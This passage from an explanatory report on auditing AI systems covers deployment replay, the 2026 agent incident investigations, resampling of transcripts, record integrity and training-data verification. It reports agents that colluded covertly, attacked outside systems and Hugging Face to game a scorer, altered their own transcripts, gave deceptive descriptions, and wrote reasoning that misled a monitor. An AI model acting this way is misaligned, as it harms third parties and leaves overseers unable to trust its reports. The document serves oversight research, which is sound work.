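The second row suggests that replaying even a single reply from the middle of a conversation can mislead an auditor, since the old model's earlier answers can influence the new model. This problem wasn't visible in overall pass rates. In a separate comparison, models passed 35.0% of cases with replayed messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who responded to them. The table doesn't show how often replay would mislead an auditor in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with opposite results and the users were simulated.

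### Did replayed conversations predict behaviour after release?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used GPT-5 to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with the newer model's rates in real use after its release. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

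| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, previous model (GPT-5.2) | Predicted rate, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5 across three releases, and that the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if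 it had searched for something. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21.

Predicting changes in these rates is a harder test. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54%). But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least that much, although nobody could have known before release which categories those would be.

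Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, and these did not significantly outperform either alternative. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, but before looking at the results. In its summary, OpenAI calls the predictions pre-registered without mentioning the revision.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product rather than from the use of old conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These results are more encouraging than TurnFlow's, probably because Williams and colleagues counted faults in single replies and averaged over many conversations, while TurnFlow's scenarios depend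 on how a whole conversation develops.

Replay is harder with agents, because the result of a tool call depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tool results. An AI judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

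Outside auditors rarely have recent private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through five OpenAI models. For three GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which WildChat's mostly short chats seldom involve.

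Replay can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The log also omits requests that people never made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users may not have submitted some tasks because the old system was too slow, and that staff may have sent difficult ones elsewhere. A better system might attract those tasks, but replaying the old log wouldn't show how it handles them.

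## What did the 2026 incident investigations learn from transcripts, and what needed the model?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators had to explain these particular events, whereas Williams and colleagues had replayed ordinary chats to estimate how often faults occur. In OpenAI's case, outside researchers worked from records and could not use the main model involved. Anthropic studied its own incidents by reading transcripts and then running the models again, and it revised its explanation of what had gone wrong.

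### Six days with OpenAI's records

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

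By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

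These records were enough to work out the order of events, although the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance in a command's output, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments. To test this, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. But known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any.

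The investigators also learned a good deal from the transcripts about the agents' stated reasons. Many agents had tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. An AI reader reviewed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and classed 97 as hoping to learn about the program that scored them. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. At most six considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none tried to.

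OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude some questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Other questions were in scope but hard to settle from records. METR thought that the agents had together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, but acknowledged that it was hard to judge how difficult these were without more experiments. One such experiment would give a single agent the same goal and a large budget. The transcripts also suggest that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. Running the same model on a version of the benchmark without those tasks would test this directly.

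### How more transcripts changed the account

OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts on the first visit and later added about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how much was missing.

On the second visit, they measured this by taking a random sample of messages and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%, so the investigators had been studying a group effort with transcripts from only a minority of its members.

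For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts, supplying nearly 1,200 from ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent in the set. They couldn't trace the remaining message, so the 95% interval for the share of messages covered is about 94.5% to almost 100%. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less.

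The larger set of transcripts corrected the investigators' earlier account and added detail. They had taken a name that recurred in the messages for a phase of a joint project, but it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but with nearly all the transcripts they could follow assignments from one agent to another. They also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

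### Relying on AI readers

The three investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and write reports. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and their reports came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but they often had to accept the AI's account because checking even a short extract required so much context.

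Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI reader left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered records, which were found only through follow-up work and a more specific search.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to examine the conduct of its own copies. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

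METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But with only six days, the alternative was to leave nearly all the transcripts unread. The general outline of events is well supported because many transcripts and messages agree on it. The counts of motives are weaker evidence, and the investigators had no time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail.

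### Searching 481 million transcripts

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

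Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for an independent review that METR was preparing. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

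Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes a much wider search. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Both stages had to catch an incident for the search to find it. If each stage caught 90% of the incidents it received, the search would find only 81%. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The designers also knew about these four when they planned the search, so it may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones.

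The result also depends on what counts as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases in which Claude got around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe, so they don't contradict the September finding.

### Taking the model's reasoning at face value

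In July, Anthropic had explained the three incidents mainly by what the models "believed". Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, including while it carried out a plan that harmed outsiders. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up contributed more than the model's tendencies did.

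By September Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation. It said it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It blamed the models' habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and their willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task.

The transcript was not enough to tell which of these explanations was right. A model that acts because it thinks nothing around it is real will write that it is in a simulation, but so might a model that is going to act anyway and is producing a justification. The July report had noted hints in the text. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real.

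To test whether the model could have recognised the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had called 72% part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. Of the outputs it did classify, it recognised under 2% as real.

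Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and the separate copies had none of the earlier context. The comparison shows that context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but not that its interpretation was insincere.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Most of its answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after it settled on the harmful plan, but almost none did by the time it carried the plan out. When the question included a note that the answer was private, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% without the note.

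The model's reasoning misled an AI reader too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checks transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the written reasoning. But in the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. An auditor could therefore have an AI reader check each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

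### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling means restarting a model from a point in a stored transcript to see what it does on repeated tries. Researchers can use it to test causes by editing the transcript first. Anthropic's version worked roughly as follows:

1. Cut the transcript off shortly before the action in question.
2. Leave the text unchanged, or edit one part of it, such as the output of the last tool call.
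3. Have the model continue many times from each version. If it needs tool results, another Claude model makes them up.
4. Have an AI grader check whether each continuation includes the action, and compare the rates.

If $h$ is the original transcript up to the cut, $h'$ is the edited version and $A$ is the action, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \Pr(A \mid h') - \Pr(A \mid h).$$

The stored transcript contains one continuation of $h$ and none of $h'$, so an auditor can't calculate $\Delta$ from it. With the running model, the auditor can estimate each probability as the share of reruns in which the action occurs.

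If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger signs that it was real should have made the model less likely to do so. The researchers added such signs when the model was about to commit to the harmful plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the added signs. Adding signs earlier, when the model was only exploring, also made no significant difference to what it did.

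A single line stating outright that the system was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The researchers ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. The model's reasoning openly described the company as real. The table shows how often each model went on to act against outside systems.

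| Model | Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system is real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
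| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the situation was real. After the notice about permission, nearly all its remaining actions only read data. It had hardly considered permission in the original transcript, so a reader would have had little basis for predicting this change.

The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. They count strongly against the July explanation in its simple form, because the model's statements about reality changed a great deal and its actions did not. But the model could write that a target "might be real" without expecting to harm someone. When the researchers added the signs of reality and asked directly, only 17% of answers acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems, compared with 10% without the signs, and the margins of error overlapped. The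 model may still have thought a simulation more likely. If so, its fault was going ahead despite a serious doubt, which is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness.

Habit also seems to have played a part. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. White-box tools added little. One tool, which puts internal activity into words, produced a description of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

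### One transcript is one draw

In July, Anthropic's most encouraging result had come from the internal research model. After breaking into an outside system, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. Anthropic noted that this was its most recent model and said the three incidents were consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that they were not a controlled comparison.

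When the researchers restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed down in only 5.5% of reruns with the company's real name and in none with a fictional name. The name did matter, but the original transcript recorded an unusual outcome.

Earlier in the same transcript, the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Someone reading only the transcript could not tell that this mistake was typical and the later good decision was rare.

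A low rate over ten actions doesn't mean that the model would never have stopped. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within $k$ stretches would be

$$1 - 0.945^{k},$$

which passes one half at $k = 13$, or about 130 actions. But if the model tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

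The researchers also gave the model an option that was not available in the original run. They told it that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model then stopped every time within four turns of finding that its intended target had gone offline, long before it reached any outside company. This suggests a practical remedy, but the researchers could not have learned that it would work from the original transcript alone.

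A separate incident shows the same variation without resampling. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended limits in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An auditor given one of the 43 runs at random would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### The limits of resampling

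Anthropic warns that edited evidence and made-up tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so the model may behave differently in reruns. The model also starts with a transcript that contains its earlier misbehaviour, and may simply continue it. AI graders scored the results, and people could not check every score. The company therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

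It also reports that inserting a sentence into the research model's reasoning to say that the environment was real made the model back down every time. Inserting a neutral sentence also raised the rate of backing down, from 5.5% to 14%. Interrupting the reasoning can evidently change behaviour whatever the words are, so a fair test compares an edit with both a neutral edit and the untouched transcript.

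Despite the July mistake, Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Both depend on the model giving an accurate and honest account of why it acted. They are therefore least useful when the model's honesty is in question, which is when resampling helps most.

Resampling is also less informative about a model that did not produce the transcript. When given Mythos 5's transcript up to the moment of decision, the newer Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time. But when the researchers ran a broadly similar simulated exercise from the start, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The simulation was also weak evidence in some respects, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved had usually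 concluded, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

Even with the transcripts, the models and the training records, Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find a way to reduce it. Starting from a copy of the model saved partway through training, the researchers trained another version with more exercises that rewarded it for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

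## How can an auditor tell that the records are genuine and complete?

METR's investigators had to work out how many transcripts they were missing, and found that agents had altered some of those they had. Any auditor who relies on the audited organisation for records faces similar problems. The organisation may supply a different dataset from the one it used (substitution), leave out part of the record (omission), or hand over records that a person or an AI agent has changed (alteration). Any of these can happen without bad intent, and the two cases of omission described next, at Facebook and Anthropic, were apparently accidents.

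### Half of Facebook's US users

Through the research consortium Social Science One, Facebook gave academics data on which web links its users viewed, clicked and shared. In September 2021 the company admitted an error in the US data. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. A co-chair of the consortium, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, said dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020.

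Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a professor at Urbino University, discovered that the data Facebook gave researchers was incomplete when it failed to match the company's "Widely Viewed Content Report". An omission is hard to notice from the dataset alone, so a second source is very useful. Both of these sources came from Facebook, however, and if the same users had been missing from both, the comparison might not have revealed the omission.

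In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reported that the corrected data lowered their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 from 10% to 7%. Facebook had also disclosed that the dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares. This restriction distorted the estimate more, because fake news is more likely than other material to reach that number. In a representative sample without the restriction, the share was 2.5%.

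### A log with no entries

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of omission in its Risk Report of August 2026, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Contractors use the company's human-feedback platforms to chat with models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use stopped the classifiers on these platforms from blocking help with biological weapons. It also turned off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

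An auditor who asked for the log of flagged conversations would have found nothing from these platforms, and could not have told from that log whether anyone had misused the models. Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

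The red-teaming transcripts deserved a closer look because Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Even if a random sample of 30 transcripts is clean, about 35 of the 378 could still be bad.

Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover these platforms. The company now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". For the August report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left anything out. Claude objected that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full. Readers could not have discovered the first problem from the published text. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own model and took 24 minutes, so the review is a poor substitute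 for an outside audit.

An auditor looking for gaps also needs to know what the record is supposed to cover. After Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. The search behind those figures had missed a fourth incident.

### Fixing a record with a hash

Alteration is easier to detect than omission, provided that somebody prepares for it. The developer can make a cryptographic commitment, which works as follows:

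1. While collecting the data, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of each document.
2. The developer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until a single hash remains.
3. The developer publishes this final hash, or deposits it with somebody who records the date.
4. Later, the auditor receives the documents, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published hash.

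If anyone has changed a single character, the final hashes will differ. The pairing in step 2, known as a Merkle tree, also lets the auditor check one document without seeing the others. For a collection of a billion documents, this takes about 30 additional hashes.

For a growing log, the operator can include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Deleting an entry from the middle then breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the most recent entries without breaking it, so the operator has to deposit the latest hash regularly.

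A commitment shows that nobody has changed the record since the date of the hash, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with. If Facebook had published a hash of its dataset in February 2020, researchers could have confirmed that they had the file the company released, but the hash would not have revealed that half the users were missing. Similarly, a hash of an agent's transcript is useful only if the operator computes it before the agent can edit the text.

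### Rerunning parts of the training

Even a complete and unaltered dataset may not be the one that produced a particular model. A hash of the data contains no information about the weights, so an auditor needs evidence from the training run or the model itself to connect the two.

An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, used checkpoints as this evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced a stricter version, proof-of-training-data, meant to work even against a cheat with more computing power than the original training required. The developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

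First, the verifier checks the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer must generate both from a number, or seed, that depends on every document:

$$s = H\big(h_1 \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, h_n \,\Vert\, r\big).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th of $n$ documents, $\Vert$ means joining end to end, and $r$ is a random number that the developer picks. Changing one document changes the whole order, so it is very hard for a developer to invent a different dataset after training that would have led to the same weights.

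Next, the verifier looks for signs of memorisation. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it. For document $d$ and checkpoint $W$, the measure is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d,$$

which should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained $d$. Testing 1% of the documents is enough to see the pattern. The verifier also measures how far the weights moved in each segment.

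Finally, the verifier reruns the segments that look suspicious, along with others picked at random. Each rerun starts from the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data the developer declared, and produces new weights $\hat W_i$ to compare with the reported $W_i$. Small variations in hardware prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts the segment if the difference is small relative to the distance the weights travelled:

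$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)} < \epsilon.$$

| What a dishonest developer does | What the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints have not memorised their own segments |
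| Trains on extra data without declaring it | The weights move too far, and a rerun gives a different result |
| Skips data it claims to have used | Too many of the declared documents show no jump in memorisation |

The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting reruns. They detected undeclared program code that added only 5% to the data in one segment. But a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected because it might not change the weights enough to look suspicious. The verifier would then have to rely on rerunning segments chosen at random. Rerunning three of the 18 segments would have about a 90% chance of including one with undeclared data if nine segments contained it, but a 17% chance if only one did.

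Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which may involve very little text. The poisoning experiments showed that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to fix the data before training on it. The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights, which commercial developers may be reluctant to reveal, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes about the earlier scheme.

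### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to XGBoost, a popular method that makes predictions with decision trees. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running the training algorithm on that dataset produces that model, without showing the verifier either one. Such a proof would rule out substitution, but an auditor would still need to learn what the dataset contained.

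Proving that a model was trained as recorded is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published figures for two systems. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, and ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million weights. At Kaizen's rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and that estimate doesn't adjust for GPT-2 having 12 times as many weights as the image classifier.

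Proofs take less computation when fine-tuning trains only a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports averages of 16.8 and 31.2 seconds per step for two sizes of add-on, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. A laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

Liang and colleagues shortened the proving time by proving a model's test score instead. In their scheme, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, they put the time at 41 to 59 seconds, and for one with 13 billion at 131 seconds. They got these figures by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer. The scheme could stop a developer from answering an auditor's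 queries with a different model, but it doesn't show what data the developer used.

Proofs that a model produced a given output have advanced further than proofs of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that supports models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

### Asking the model

An auditor may have no cooperation from the developer, only a text and the ability to query the model. Membership inference tries to determine from the model's responses whether it was trained on that text. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested this on commercial classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier responds to its own training data.

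Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, describe the method as a statistical test. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that the developer trained model $f$ without text $x$, and $H_1$ that the text was included. The simplest test statistic is the model's loss on the text, $\ell(f, x)$, which, like perplexity, counts as evidence for $H_1$ when it is low. Stronger methods ask how much more likely that loss is under one hypothesis than the other:

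$$\Lambda = \frac{p\big(\ell(f,x) \mid H_1\big)}{p\big(\ell(f,x) \mid H_0\big)}.$$

To estimate the two probabilities, researchers train many reference models, some with the text and some without. An outsider can't do this for a commercial chatbot because the rest of the training data is secret and training even one such model costs too much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish the false positive rate of such a test on a commercial model, so a low loss on an ordinary text can't prove that the developer used it.

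Several early studies of language models reported more promising results, but they often compared training texts with texts written after the model's training cut-off. Their methods scored a text from the training data above one from outside it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one comparison, the training examples were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the others were from after 2023. A program could separate many of these by looking for recent dates, without querying the model.

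In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues removed this flaw by choosing at random which texts each model trained on. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When models saw each text once, as is common in pretraining, the same measure ranged from 55% to 70%. Repetition made detection easier. For a model with 44 million weights, the measure rose from 62% to 74% when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. An outside auditor should expect to do worse, because the researchers knew how the target models had been trained and had enough computing power to use 128 reference models for each test.

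Dataset inference combines the evidence from many texts. If a method scores only 55% on single texts, comparing 1,000 suspected training texts with 1,000 similar texts from outside the training data could still produce a difference of about four standard errors. The two groups have to be similar because a large sample also makes irrelevant differences between them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues object even to using an author's unpublished drafts for comparison. Other websites may quote or discuss the published version, so a model could predict that version better than the drafts without having trained on the published text itself. Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid this problem, as in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026).

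A publisher can get much stronger evidence by adding a random nine-digit number to an article before putting it online. Later, somebody with access to the model's probabilities computes its loss on the real number and on the alternatives. If the developer did not use the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest $k$ of $N$ possible numbers is at most $k/N$. With a billion possible numbers, the chance of ranking in the lowest 1,000 is at most one in a million. The publisher must be able to show that the number was random, and could do so by committing to it in advance. An ordinary rank is little evidence that the developer left the article out, since a model may learn almost nothing from a number that appears only once in its training data.

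Developers can also weaken membership tests by training on paraphrases. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on paraphrases of the original texts. Nine membership tests became much less accurate on the originals, although the model had learned from their content. The researchers concluded that such tests cannot settle a copyright dispute on their own.

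Linking a dataset to a particular model therefore usually requires access to the model or to checkpoints from its training. The main exception is when the developer discloses what it trained on. Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US copyright case over books used for training, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. If a developer admits nothing, outsiders can test a model only for texts they already have, so they can't rule out that it also trained on a collection nobody has thought to ask about.

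## What records and what model access does the law give auditors?

The law can sometimes force a developer to disclose information, and what it must disclose depends mainly on who is asking. Regulators in the European Union will be able to demand whole datasets and, in some circumstances, access to the model. People who sue a developer can obtain training data and chat logs through the courts. Most researchers and journalists get only a short public summary. Laws that require an outside audit, such as New York City's Local Law 144 for hiring tools, are still uncommon.

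### Data and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test them to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, consider this standard difficult to meet but, because of those qualifying phrases, not impossible. An auditor could check representativeness by counting, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with photographs, but would first have to decide which population the data should represent.

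Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk and monitor how it is working. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so their logs may lack the scores an auditor needs to calculate impact ratios.

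The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a complaint takes a year to reach an authority, they may already have lawfully deleted the relevant entries.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

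### When European authorities can examine the model

The Act as adopted in 2024 gives different bodies different kinds of access:

| Provision | Who gets access | What they get | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules | Documentation and the training, validation and test datasets | They need it for their work |
| Article 74 | The same authorities | Source code | They need it to assess compliance, and checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient" |
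| Article 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators | Documentation | They need it to carry out their mandate |
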